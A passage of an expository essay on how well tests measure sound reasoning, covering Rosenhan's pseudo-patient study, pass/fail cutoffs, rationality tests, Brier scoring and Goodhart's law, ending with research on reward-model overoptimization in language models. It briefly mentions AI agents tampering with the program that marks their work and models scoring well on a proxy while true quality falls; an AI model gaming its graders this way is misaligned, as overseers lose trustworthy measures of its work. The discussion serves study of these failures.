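Eight people with no history of serious psychiatric symptoms sought admission to 12 American hospitals. They complained of hearing voices that seemed to say "empty", "hollow" and "thud". They gave false names, and some gave false occupations, but according to Rosenhan they otherwise told the truth about their lives and stopped faking symptoms once they reached the ward. All 12 hospitals admitted them, eleven with a diagnosis of schizophrenia and one with a diagnosis of manic depression. The stays lasted 7 to 52 days, averaging 19, and ended with the diagnosis "in remission".

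Rosenhan found no sign that the staff had suspected anybody. But during the first three stays, 35 of the 118 patients on the admissions wards voiced suspicions, and some guessed that the pseudo-patient was a journalist or a professor. We can't tell whether these patients were better judges than the staff without knowing how often they also took genuine patients for journalists.

Staff at a research and teaching hospital doubted that they would make such mistakes. Rosenhan told them that one or more pseudo-patients would try to get in during the next three months, and asked them to rate each new patient. For 41 of the 193 patients, at least one member of staff was highly confident that the patient was a pseudo-patient. For 23, at least one psychiatrist suspected it, and for 19, both a psychiatrist and another member of staff did. Rosenhan had sent nobody, and he argued that a diagnostic process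 so open to massive errors could not be very reliable.

The warning in effect moved the staff's cutoff, and they began to make the opposite mistake. But the base rate explains much of the result. Even if a few pseudo-patients had come, nearly all of the 193 patients would have been genuine, so most suspicions were bound to be wrong. Counting every patient whom at least one person suspected also inflates the total. If five people had rated each patient independently and each had wrongly suspected one patient in twenty, together they would have suspected about 44 patients.

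The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer was a fierce critic of Rosenhan's study. Spitzer (1976), in *More on Pseudoscience in Science and the Case for Psychiatric Diagnosis*, granted that psychiatrists had failed to detect people who were faking symptoms, but he found this unremarkable and called Rosenhan's argument "logic in remission". The pseudo-patients had said that they had been hearing voices for weeks and were willing to enter hospital. Spitzer thought this could justify a provisional diagnosis of schizophrenia, according to Rybakowski (2023) in *The fiftieth anniversary of the article that shook up psychiatry*.

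Spitzer and Rosenhan also drew opposite conclusions from the discharge diagnoses. Ruscio (2015) explains in *Rosenhan Pseudopatient Study* that Spitzer collected data suggesting that hospitals rarely discharged patients as "in remission". If so, the staff who gave the pseudopatients this diagnosis had noticed that they no longer had symptoms. Rosenhan was testing whether the hospitals recognised sanity, so he counted the same words as a failure. The two men disagreed partly because Rosenhan had reduced a more detailed judgement to "sane" or "insane".

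Much later, the journalist Susannah Cahalan found evidence that Rosenhan's article was unreliable. In the Distillations podcast episode *The Fraud That Transformed Psychiatry* (2024), she describes the medical record from his own stay as the first pseudo-patient. According to the record, he told the hospital that he put copper pots over his ears to keep out the noises, and that he had been suicidal for months. The article mentions neither claim. It also quotes a case summary, supposedly from a patient's file, that Cahalan concluded was invented.

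Cahalan could identify only one of the other seven pseudo-patients, Bill Underwood, who says he did get in with just the three words. She also found a ninth, Harry Lando, who had enjoyed his time in hospital. Rosenhan left Lando's results out, explaining in a footnote that Lando had falsified parts of his personal history. Rosenhan had done the same, so by that rule he should have left out his own results too.

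Scull (2020), in *How a fraudulent experiment set psychiatry back decades*, thinks the six missing people are probably fictitious, but admits this is almost impossible to prove after so long. (Scull advised Cahalan during her research.) Rybakowski is milder and still regards Rosenhan's article as an important event in the history of psychiatry. Ruscio counted 867 citations of it by the end of 2012, while no paper critical of it had more than 42. But the medical record alone makes Rosenhan's figures useless as error rates, whether or not the missing six existed, because it shows that at least one hospital admitted a man who had described much more serious symptoms than the article reported.

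### The case for a yes or a no

Many decisions have only two outcomes, so someone has to set a cutoff, however detailed the evidence is. An employer hires a candidate or doesn't, a licensing board allows a doctor to practise or doesn't, and a company releases an AI model or holds it back.

Announcing a cutoff in advance also makes it harder for an examiner to favour particular candidates, and lets different examiners reach the same result. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a paper on heart patients, similarly argues that cutoffs chosen beforehand can be easier to use at the bedside and easier to reproduce, though they lose some detail. American psychiatry adopted this kind of cutoff after Rosenhan's article. According to Scull, patients received a diagnosis under the 1980 diagnostic manual if they had enough symptoms from a list, which at least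 in theory made psychiatrists in different cities more likely to agree, though they could still agree on a wrong diagnosis.

These are good reasons to make a binary decision, but not to throw away the score beforehand. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* notes that cancer doctors need categories to make decisions, but statisticians can analyse the data without them. According to *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer*, splitting a continuous measurement in two can lose as much information as discarding a third of the data. By that estimate, an examiner who tested 300 people and kept only the verdicts would be roughly as well informed as one who tested 200 and kept the scores.

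Different institutions may also use the same score for different decisions. A school might reasonably accept a reasoner who scored 65 for a training course, while a hospital hiring for unsupervised work might want 80. Neither can apply its own standard if the examiner reports only that the reasoner passed.

### Alternatives to a single verdict

An examiner could report a profile, with separate scores for different subjects and levels of difficulty. Ada's would show 95% for algebra and 35% for testimony, which would be much more useful than a pass-or-fail verdict to anyone choosing a juror. But a profile needs many more questions. If a reasoner gets 80% of 400 independent questions right, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. If the examiner divides those questions equally among ten subjects, the margin for each subject is about 12 points. Somebody also has to decide which subjects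 to separate, and may miss the one that matters.

An interval shows how far a score could be off. Someone who gets 62 out of 100 independent questions right has a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 72%, and a cutoff of 60% falls well inside it. This interval accounts only for the luck of which questions came up. To account for good and bad days as well, the examiner has to test at least some people more than once.

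The examiner could also decline to give a verdict in doubtful cases. *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?* points out that some patients will inevitably be neither clearly normal nor clearly abnormal, and that any cutoff among them is arbitrary. Suppose the examiner tests 100 sound and 900 unsound reasoners, passes those who score at least 70, fails those who score below 50, and calls the rest undetermined. Compared with a single cutoff of 60, false passes fall from 90 to 9, and false fails from 10 to 1, but 370 reasoners get no verdict. The examiner needs a second test for these reasoners, preferably one that doesn't repeat the faults of the first, and a rule for what they may do in the meantime.

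People do use such a category when they have it. In a later dispute over Rosenhan's claims, Spitzer and colleagues gave clinicians a written description of a woman's case. Psychiatric News' *Data at Odds With Slater's Findings* reports that 56 of the 74 respondents avoided a specific diagnosis. Of these, 39 chose "psychosis not otherwise specified" and 17 said they couldn't make a diagnosis. Yet 63 of the 74 said they would refer the woman to an outpatient clinic, so most of them could decide what to do next despite their doubt about the diagnosis.

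If there must be a single cutoff, the examiner can set it by the cost of each error. Let *p* be the probability that a reasoner with a given score is sound, *C*ₚ the cost of a false pass, and *C*ᶠ the cost of a false fail. Passing the reasoner has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*ₚ, and failing them has an expected cost of *pC*ᶠ. Passing is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > *C*ₚ / (*C*ₚ + *C*ᶠ).

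If the two errors are equally bad, the examiner should pass anyone who is more likely than not to be sound. In the group with 900 unsound reasoners, that means a cutoff of about 68. If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false fail, *p* has to exceed 90%, and the cutoff rises to about 77. In the group with 500 of each, the cutoffs are 60 and about 68. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, which draws its lessons from tuberculosis, likewise recommends that testing policies take account of the disease and population in each setting.

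This method requires an estimate of the base rate, which may be mostly a guess. With the original cutoff of 60, 32% of the reasoners who pass would be sound if one in twenty of all those tested were sound, but 69% would be if one in five were. The examiner also has to quantify the harm from false passes and from false fails, though the two may affect different people. A licensing board is likely to hear about the incompetent doctors it passed, but much less likely to hear about the competent ones it failed. Unless it follows up some of the people it failed, it may underestimate the harm from false fails and set the cutoff too high.

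## How well do tests of human rationality work?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested people's reasoning with short puzzles that have one right answer, and researchers now give many of the same puzzles to language models. Most people get the best-known puzzles wrong. Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about how many of these failures are false fails, in which the experimenter marked a sensible answer wrong.

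### Three classic puzzles

Peter Wason introduced his selection task in 1966. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter proposes the rule that any card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other, and asks which cards you must turn over to find out whether it is true. The right answer is A and 7, because either card could pair an A with a number other than 3, which would break the rule. The 3 doesn't matter, because the rule allows other letters to go with a 3. Usually fewer than one person in ten gets this right, and the most common answer is A and 3.

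People do much better when the rule is a familiar social one. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave students a version about travel destinations, and 17 out of 214 chose the right cards. When the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, 143 out of 215 chose correctly. The logic is the same in both versions, so neither result alone shows how well the students reason about "if".

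Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the Linda problem in 1983. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. But 85% of participants ranked it higher, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

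Shane Frederick's 2005 Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) takes a couple of minutes. Each of its three questions, slightly shortened here, has a tempting wrong answer.

| Question | Tempting answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long would 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
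| Lily pads on a lake double in area every day and cover the whole lake on day 48. On which day did they cover half of it? | Day 24 | Day 47 |

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Only about 30% of undergraduates give the right answer, 5 cents (Bialek and Pennycook, 2017, *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures*), and almost everyone else says 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

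### Can an experiment show that people are irrational?

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that experiments like these can't show that people are irrational. *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (reprinted in 2008) begins with the apparent paradox that psychologists had drawn bleak conclusions about human reasoning from experiments on students, yet modern institutions recruit from those same students and still function.

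Cohen's main argument is that people's competence in reasoning can't conflict with the norms of reasoning. He held that we can justify a rule of logic or probability only by appealing to ordinary people's intuitions about which inferences are good, and that a theory of human competence has to be based on the same intuitions. If people seem to give wrong answers, the cause must be something other than faulty competence, such as a lapse of attention, a lack of education, or an experimenter who has applied the wrong norm.

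One difficulty is that people's intuitions change when they think more. Many who fail Wason's task reportedly accept the standard answer once someone explains it. Cohen could reply that they had the competence all along and failed to use it. That may be right, but someone who makes the same mistake every time a certain kind of problem comes up will still do bad work.

A related objection is that participants may be correctly answering a different question. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" might take the first to mean that she isn't a feminist, in which case ranking the second higher is not a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by rewording the first statement to explicitly cover both feminist and non-feminist bank tellers. The error rate fell from 85% to 57%, so the ambiguity seems to explain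 some of the failures but not most of them. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater similarly argued that in Wason's task, A and 3 can be the best cards to turn over if people treat the rule as a hypothesis that is probably true or probably false and look for the most informative evidence.

### Stanovich and West's reply

Stanovich and West answered these objections by checking whether the same people make mistakes on different tasks. Scores on different reasoning tasks correlated, typically at about 0.25 to 0.40, which suggests that some people are consistently better at them. If errors were only momentary lapses, someone who made one on the Linda problem would be no more likely than anyone else to make one on Wason's task.

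They used a similar argument against the claim that experimenters had the wrong norm or that participants had sensibly read the question another way. If either were true, more able people would have no obvious reason to favour the standard answer, yet they do. Students who solved the travel version of Wason's task had scored an average of 83 points higher on the SAT, the American college entrance test, than students who failed the task. The gap was 82 points for the Linda problem.

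This is good evidence that the standard answers are related to ability, but the ability might partly be skill at working out what an examiner wants. When Stanovich and West asked about Linda using numbers of people instead of probabilities, fewer students made the mistake, and the difference in SAT scores mostly disappeared. Perhaps the clearer question helped the weaker students to reason, or perhaps it just let them see what the examiner wanted, which the stronger students had already guessed.

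The method also gives some odd results. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has a slightly under 2% chance of having the disease, because about 50 healthy people test positive for every sick one. Yet students who gave answers above 90% had higher cognitive ability on average than those who gave answers below 10%. Stanovich and West took this as a hint that the usual norm might not fit the problem, or that students who gave low answers hadn't reached them by the right calculation. The second explanation is more plausible, since the wording leaves little doubt about the arithmetic. So the ability of the people who give an answer is some evidence about whether it is right, but we still have to work the answer out.

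### Is the Cognitive Reflection Test just a maths test?

A correct answer to the bat-and-ball question might show only that someone is good at arithmetic. Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel argued that the CRT measures only this skill. They later joined Frederick, Kahneman and Andrew Meyer in an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by researchers who disagree.

In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) gave 4,407 people eight Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) questions, which have tempting wrong answers, and eight ordinary maths questions of similar difficulty. Scores on the two sets were strongly correlated (0.75). The ordinary maths questions better predicted arithmetic skill, but the CRT questions explained 38% more of the variance in scores on trick questions that needed little or no maths, and 30% more of the variance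 in choices about risk and delayed rewards. The CRT questions also predicted beliefs about evolution, religion and the paranormal somewhat better.

When the researchers then told participants which questions they had got wrong and let them try again, the average CRT score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. The new scores predicted mathematical ability better than the original scores did, but predicted performance on the other trick questions less well, as one would expect if the original test partly measured whether people stop to check their first thought. But participants corrected fewer than a quarter of their mistakes, so many of them also struggled with the maths.

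The study makes a fairly strong case that the CRT measures reflection as well as maths, but a weaker case that it measures sound reasoning in general. Preferring larger, later rewards isn't always rational, for example, since someone may need the money now, and people disagree about whether scepticism about religion is a sign of rationality.

### A comprehensive test

Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak wanted to cover much more of rational thinking with one test. Their Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which appeared in the 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*, has 20 subtests. Some measure knowledge and skill in probability, scientific reasoning and personal finance. Others measure whether people settle for the first answer that comes to mind, let an irrelevant number influence an estimate (anchoring), or prefer $85 now to $100 in three months. The CART also measures "contaminated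 mindware", beliefs that can interfere with good reasoning, such as conspiracy theories.

The short form keeps 11 of the subtests, and most people finish it in under two hours, according to the book's chapter *Associations among the Subtests*. Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the rationality quotient* (2017) give a correlation of 0.97 between the short and full forms. This suggests that the other nine subtests do little to change the ranking, but the high correlation is partly guaranteed because the full form contains the short one. It also doesn't measure whether the same person would get a similar score next month. Scores on a 38-point version with only the questions on probability and scientific reasoning correlated 0.79 with scores on the rest of the CART. This figure is more informative, and it suggests that the subtests have something in common.

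That common element might be intelligence. BPS's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlation between intelligence and individual tasks in probabilistic or scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Single tasks are noisy, however, which lowers their correlation with anything. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, used a statistical method that tries to remove this noise. They gave 331 people Wason's task, a test of the conjunction fallacy and two tests of whether people ignore base rates, along with intelligence tests. Rationality and intelligence correlated at 0.54, so they shared about 29% of their variance. Only some of the rationality tests reflected a common ability. These results don't come from the CART, but they suggest that a rationality test can measure something that an intelligence test misses,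 and that a single "rationality quotient" may combine several fairly separate skills.

There is less evidence about what CART scores predict outside the test. Scores rise with years in college, but Bayesian Investor's *Rationality Quotient* (2017), a review of the book, points out that the test's creators acknowledged this could be a selection effect. Students who stay for a fourth year may have reasoned better from the start. The evidence for related tests is stronger. Burgoyne and colleagues cite studies in which poor decision-making scores predicted delinquency in adolescents and bankruptcy in adults. In one study they cite, such scores still predicted bad outcomes after researchers controlled for people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

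Bayesian Investor also criticises some of the subtests. People get more credit for strongly rejecting a conspiracy theory than for moderately rejecting it, even if the evidence only justifies moderate confidence, so the score may measure overconfidence, or loyalty to people who admire science, as well as good reasoning. Another question uses the term "no-load mutual fund", which favours people familiar with American investment products.

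One of the CART's creators told Hale (2016) that the book was meant to show that a comprehensive test was possible, and that turning the CART into a standardised test would take more work.

### Practice and coaching

The CRT has become so popular that many participants have seen it before. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, found that 44% of 2,272 people had experience with the test or similar tasks, and that these people scored higher. In a smaller sample of 142 online volunteers, those who had seen at least one of the questions averaged 2.36 out of 3, compared with 1.48 for the rest, as Haigh (2016) reported in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*

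The difference of almost a whole question may not be due to exposure, because people who are good at these puzzles may also be more likely to remember them, or to sign up for studies that include them. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, avoided relying on memory by following 14,053 online workers, some of whom took the test as many as 25 times. Scores rose by an average of only 0.024 questions each time. From one attempt to the next, people again missed 90% of the questions they had missed before, and most spent less time on the test.

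The CRT also kept most of its predictive power. Among 1,407 workers who reported their SAT scores, the last CRT score predicted SAT scores about as well as the first did. Bialek and Pennycook compared people with and without previous experience of the CRT in six studies with about 2,500 participants. Experience did not significantly weaken the test's correlation with other measures in any of their 23 comparisons, and the correlation was stronger in three.

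One explanation is that people who don't reflect have no reason to think they got anything wrong. *Upon Repeated Reflection* (Woike, 2019) describes an experiment in which Raoelison and De Neys gave 62 people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem in one sitting. Thirty-eight were wrong from start to finish, 14 were right throughout, and only ten improved. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick go further and argue that someone who doubts an answer, looks it up and remembers the explanation has shown the disposition the test is supposed to measure.

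That argument is less convincing when people memorise the answers without understanding them. Woike notes that a website for online workers listed the correct answers as common knowledge. A version of the test with different numbers correlated more strongly with other measures than the original did, which suggests that memorisation had weakened the original. Bialek and Pennycook acknowledge that they didn't know where their participants had seen the questions, and that a lesson explaining the answers might have a different effect from just taking the test.

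Two further problems limit how far an employer can rely on these results. If scores rise generally, a correlation can survive, but more people will reach a fixed pass mark even if their ranking stays the same. Also, almost nobody in these studies had much to gain from a high score. If a job depended on it, even people who never reflect would have a good reason to look up the answer to the bat-and-ball question.

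Bayesian Investor worries most about how such candidates would behave on the CART. Anyone can claim to prefer $100 in three months when no real money is on offer. One subtest measures calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. According to Bayesian Investor, the scoring penalises overconfidence but not underconfidence, so a candidate who expects to get 70% of the questions right could claim to be only 60% sure of every answer and get a perfect score. Penalising underconfidence too would fix this. Bayesian Investor thinks the anchoring subtest would be harder to coach for, though these are a reviewer's predictions, not experimental results.

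### Yudkowsky's three levels

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to know whether anyone could teach rationality. In a 2009 essay on the site Read the Sequences, *Three Levels of Rationality Verification*, he divided the possible tests into three levels by purpose.

A reputational test checks whether a teacher or a school has any real skill. Yudkowsky compares it to a martial arts master who fights masters from other schools and doesn't lose too often. The fights show that the master is not a fraud, but they don't show which part of the training works. To find that out, researchers need an experimental test that they can give to a hundred students taught by one method and a hundred taught by another. An organisational test has to be reliable enough to select people for jobs or degrees, even when the candidates are trying to game it.

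Some measures work only for experiments. Yudkowsky's example is asking people to rate their happiness from 1 to 10. Averaged over a hundred people, the answers are quite informative. But if a hedge fund hired only happy people, every applicant would say 10.

Tests detect differences between groups more reliably than differences between individuals, partly because of noise. Suppose a course improves people's reasoning by 3 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 15. With 500 people randomly assigned to take the course and 500 to go without, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 0.95 points, so researchers would probably detect the improvement. Now suppose an employer compares two candidates whose true abilities differ by 3 points, and each score includes random error with a standard deviation of 10. The better candidate will score higher only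 about 58% of the time.

Averaging doesn't remove the effects of gaming, because candidates who game a test all push their scores in the same direction. This matters less in a randomised experiment, since both groups usually have the same weak motive to cheat. In a selection test the motive is strong, and candidates who cheat gain an advantage over honest ones. By this standard the CRT and the CART are useful at the experimental level, but there is little reason to trust either at the organisational level.

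### Forecasting and the Brier score

Forecasting is harder to game, because nobody can memorise the answer to a question about something that hasn't happened yet. Forecasters give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them when the results are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its simplest form, if a forecaster gives an event the probability *q*, the score is

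(*q* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always right scores 0.

Suppose a forecaster really believes that the probability is *p*, but may report some other number, *q*. The expected score, by the forecaster's own lights, is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

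The forecaster can't change the last term, *p*(1 − *p*). The term before it is never negative and is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the best policy is to report one's honest belief. For example, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, and 0.25 for saying 50% or 90%. Deliberate underconfidence, which would work on the CART's calibration subtest, makes the expected Brier score worse.

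The best-known forecasting tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, invited teams of researchers to compete on roughly 500 questions about world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Tetlock had earlier collected predictions from 284 political experts and found that on average they did little better than simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change.

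The volunteers' results were more encouraging. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned some of them to a short course in probabilistic reasoning, which improved their accuracy by roughly 10%. Working in teams also helped. The project called the top 2% of forecasters each year "superforecasters", and about 70% of them kept that status the following year. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. This is strong evidence of a lasting difference between forecasters, though the superforecasters worked together in teams after their first year, which probably helped them stay ahead.

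Even a good scoring rule needs many questions to tell two forecasters apart. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% each time while another says 60%. The first will score better on average, but by only 0.01. That difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions.

The rule also encourages honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score, and a prize for first place can give them a different goal. Suppose ten independent events are each 70% likely, and 99 honest forecasters say 70% every time. A gambler who says 100% every time has a worse expected score, 0.30 instead of 0.21. But the gambler beats all the others if nine or ten of the events happen, which has about a 15% chance. An honest hundredth forecaster would only tie with the rest.

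A good Brier score is direct evidence of reliable judgement about the kinds of event in the tournament, which may be all a reliabilist wants. It is weaker evidence about the reasoning behind the forecasts, since someone could score well by copying the odds from a betting market. Organisers also need questions that will have clear answers reasonably soon, so most of IARPA's questions were about events less than a year or so away. The results don't show whether the same people would be good at predicting events decades ahead, or at deciding what to do about them.

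## Why does optimising for a score change what the score measures?

A happiness rating stops being informative once an employer uses it to decide whom to hire. Economists ran into the same problem with monetary policy. Charles Goodhart of the Bank of England wrote in 1975 that a pattern seen in statistics tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law for social statistics, possibly before Goodhart proposed his (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He added that the indicator would tend to corrupt the process it was supposed to monitor. For example, a school that drills pupils for a test may end up with worse teaching as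 well as a misleading score.

Most people know Goodhart's law in a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the law in 1996 and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularising his version a year later.

Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, thinks the popular version of Goodhart's law claims too much. A thermostat has a target temperature, and temperature is still a good measure of what the thermostat is meant to control. A campaign to eliminate smallpox can sensibly aim for fewer cases. Davies adds in a later post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, that Goodhart advised on the 1989 law that introduced inflation targeting in New Zealand, so he can hardly have opposed targets in general. On this reading, Goodhart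 was warning about proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something else. The British money supply had moved fairly steadily with prices and economic activity, but the relationship broke down when policymakers tried to use the money supply to control them.

A reader of the later post objected that almost every measure is indirect. For example, a count of smallpox cases includes only those that doctors detect or report, and an official could lower it by testing fewer people.

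Davies also thinks "teaching to the test" is a misleading name for failing to test the outcomes one wants. That criticism is fair for a bad exam but hard to act on when the outcome is sound reasoning, because nobody can observe soundness directly. Every score on a reasoning test is therefore a proxy, and even Goodhart's narrower version of the law applies to it.

### Four ways a score can separate from a skill

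Manheim and Garrabrant divide the effects of Goodhart's law into four types, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens whenever someone selects people by an imperfect score. The candidate who comes top of a thousand in a logic exam is probably good at logic, but was probably also lucky with the questions. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, since no measure is exact.

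In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones. Suppose an examiner notices that pupils who write more working usually reason better, and starts giving marks for length. The rule may work for answers between half a page and two pages long, but a fifteen-page answer is probably padded.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone raises a score by means other than improving the skill it is meant to measure. A teacher might show a class how to eliminate unlikely options in a multiple-choice logic test, which would raise the pupils' marks without improving their logic. At the extreme, the teacher could alter the marks.

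Finally, *adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with their own goals who reacts to the examiner's choice of measure, such as a job applicant who looks up the answers to the Cognitive Reflection Test. Manheim and Garrabrant think this type is closest to Campbell's law. It also covers AI agents that tamper with the program that marks their work.

Training can make a score a worse measure of a skill in several of these ways, even if nobody means to cheat. For instance, a language model's training data may contain a public benchmark's questions without the developers knowing.

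### How much skill does a high score imply?

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of skill and error, which are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0. The expected skill of someone with a score of *s* is then

*s* × Var(skill) / (Var(skill) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies between candidates. (Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a more general version.) If skill and error both have a variance of 1, they contribute equally to differences in scores, so someone who scores 2 has an expected skill of 1.

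Now suppose that some candidates spend weeks practising for this particular test while others do nothing, and that the practice is unrelated to skill. If this raises the variance of the error from 1 to 3, skill accounts for only a quarter of the variance in scores. A score of 2 then implies an expected skill of 0.5, half of what it implied before.

Here practice makes scores more uneven but leaves the average unchanged. If it also raised the average score by 1, a score of 2 would imply an expected skill of only 0.25. If practice raised everyone's score equally, an examiner who knew about the increase could subtract it. Uneven preparation is harder to correct, because the examiner doesn't know whose scores to reduce.

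A higher score still implies higher expected skill. In a group of 1,000 candidates, the top scorer has an expected skill of about 2.3 before the extra preparation and 1.6 after. An average candidate has a skill of 0, and the most skilled has about 3.2. In this simple model, preparation makes selecting by score less useful but never harmful.

Coaching can do more damage to a pass-or-fail test. The earlier test passes 90% of sound reasoners and 10% of unsound ones, so with 500 candidates of each kind, 450 sound and 50 unsound candidates pass, and 90% of those who pass are sound. Suppose a coaching company then teaches the unsound candidates to recognise the usual questions, and their pass rate rises to 60%. Then 300 of them pass, and only 450 of the 750 candidates who pass, or 60%, are sound.

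If only 100 of the 1,000 candidates are sound, the share of chosen candidates who are sound falls from 50% to 14%. That is only slightly better than the 10% the employer would get by choosing at random.

The examiner could respond by raising the pass mark. With the bell curves used earlier for this test, a rise in the unsound pass rate from 10% to 60% means that coaching added about 15 points to the average unsound candidate's score. Raising the pass mark from 60 to about 75 would bring that rate back down to 10%, but only about 41% of sound candidates would pass without coaching. So coaching unsound reasoners can also harm sound ones, who may need coaching themselves to keep up.

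### Why very large errors matter most

If a few scores are far too high, selecting only the very top scorers can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose 10,000 people take a logic exam with 200 questions. The best honest candidate gets 160 right, but ten people have stolen the answers and get all 200. An employer who hires the top 1,000 gets 990 honest high scorers and ten cheats, but one who hires only the top ten gets only cheats. If the cheats are average reasoners, this is no better than hiring ten candidates at random, and it is worse if weak reasoners are more likely to steal the answers.

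Mathematicians describe this difference by how heavy a distribution's tails are, meaning how slowly extreme values become rarer. The bell curve has light tails, so an error of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of three. In a heavy-tailed distribution, an error twice as large might be only eight times rarer.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the error. They study how *G* changes as one keeps only the cases with higher and higher values of *M*. They call Goodhart's law weak if further selection becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful. When both *G* and *ξ* follow bell curves, the correlation between *M* and *G* among the selected cases shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. When *G* lies between 0 and 1 and the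 error has a heavy, power-law tail, the expected value of *G* first rises and then falls back to what it would have been without selection.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for a wider range of distributions. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

E[*G* | *M* ≥ *t*] → E[*G*]

as the cutoff *t* rises, so the selected cases end up no better than average. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value of the goal instead grows without limit. The reason is that an extremely high total needs an explanation. With heavy-tailed errors, one giant error is by far the likeliest, as with the stolen answers. With light-tailed errors, a giant error is so unlikely that a high value of the goal probably contributed too.

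The tail of the goal's distribution also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if the goal and the error both follow power laws and the error has the thinner tail, the measure becomes a better guide to the goal under selection. The highest scores then mostly belong to people with exceptional skill.

These results mostly assume that error is independent of the goal. If it isn't, selection can push the goal below average, for example when the weakest candidates are the most likely to cheat. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst values of the goal come with the heaviest-tailed errors, and strong enough selection makes the expected goal infinitely bad. Majka and El-Mhamdi study two other kinds of dependence. When the goal and error follow bell curves, the correlation among the selected cases still fades, but the goal keeps improving if it varies more than the error. They call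 this benign. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and selection drives the expected goal to its minimum.

When errors are thick-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that choosing people or AI systems by test score may be counterproductive if less than a certain fraction of candidates is selected. That fraction is √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation between the measure and the goal. A correlation of 0.9, which would be excellent for a psychological test, supports choosing roughly the top half. Choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is much less strict when errors follow a bell curve, so an employer needs to know how the errors are distributed as well as the correlation.

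### Experiments with reward models

Developers of language models have seen a proxy fail as they optimised for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and use it as a proxy for what people want. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

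Measuring the damage directly would require a huge number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by replacing human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. Then they optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

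They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-*n*, the gain in the gold score closely followed
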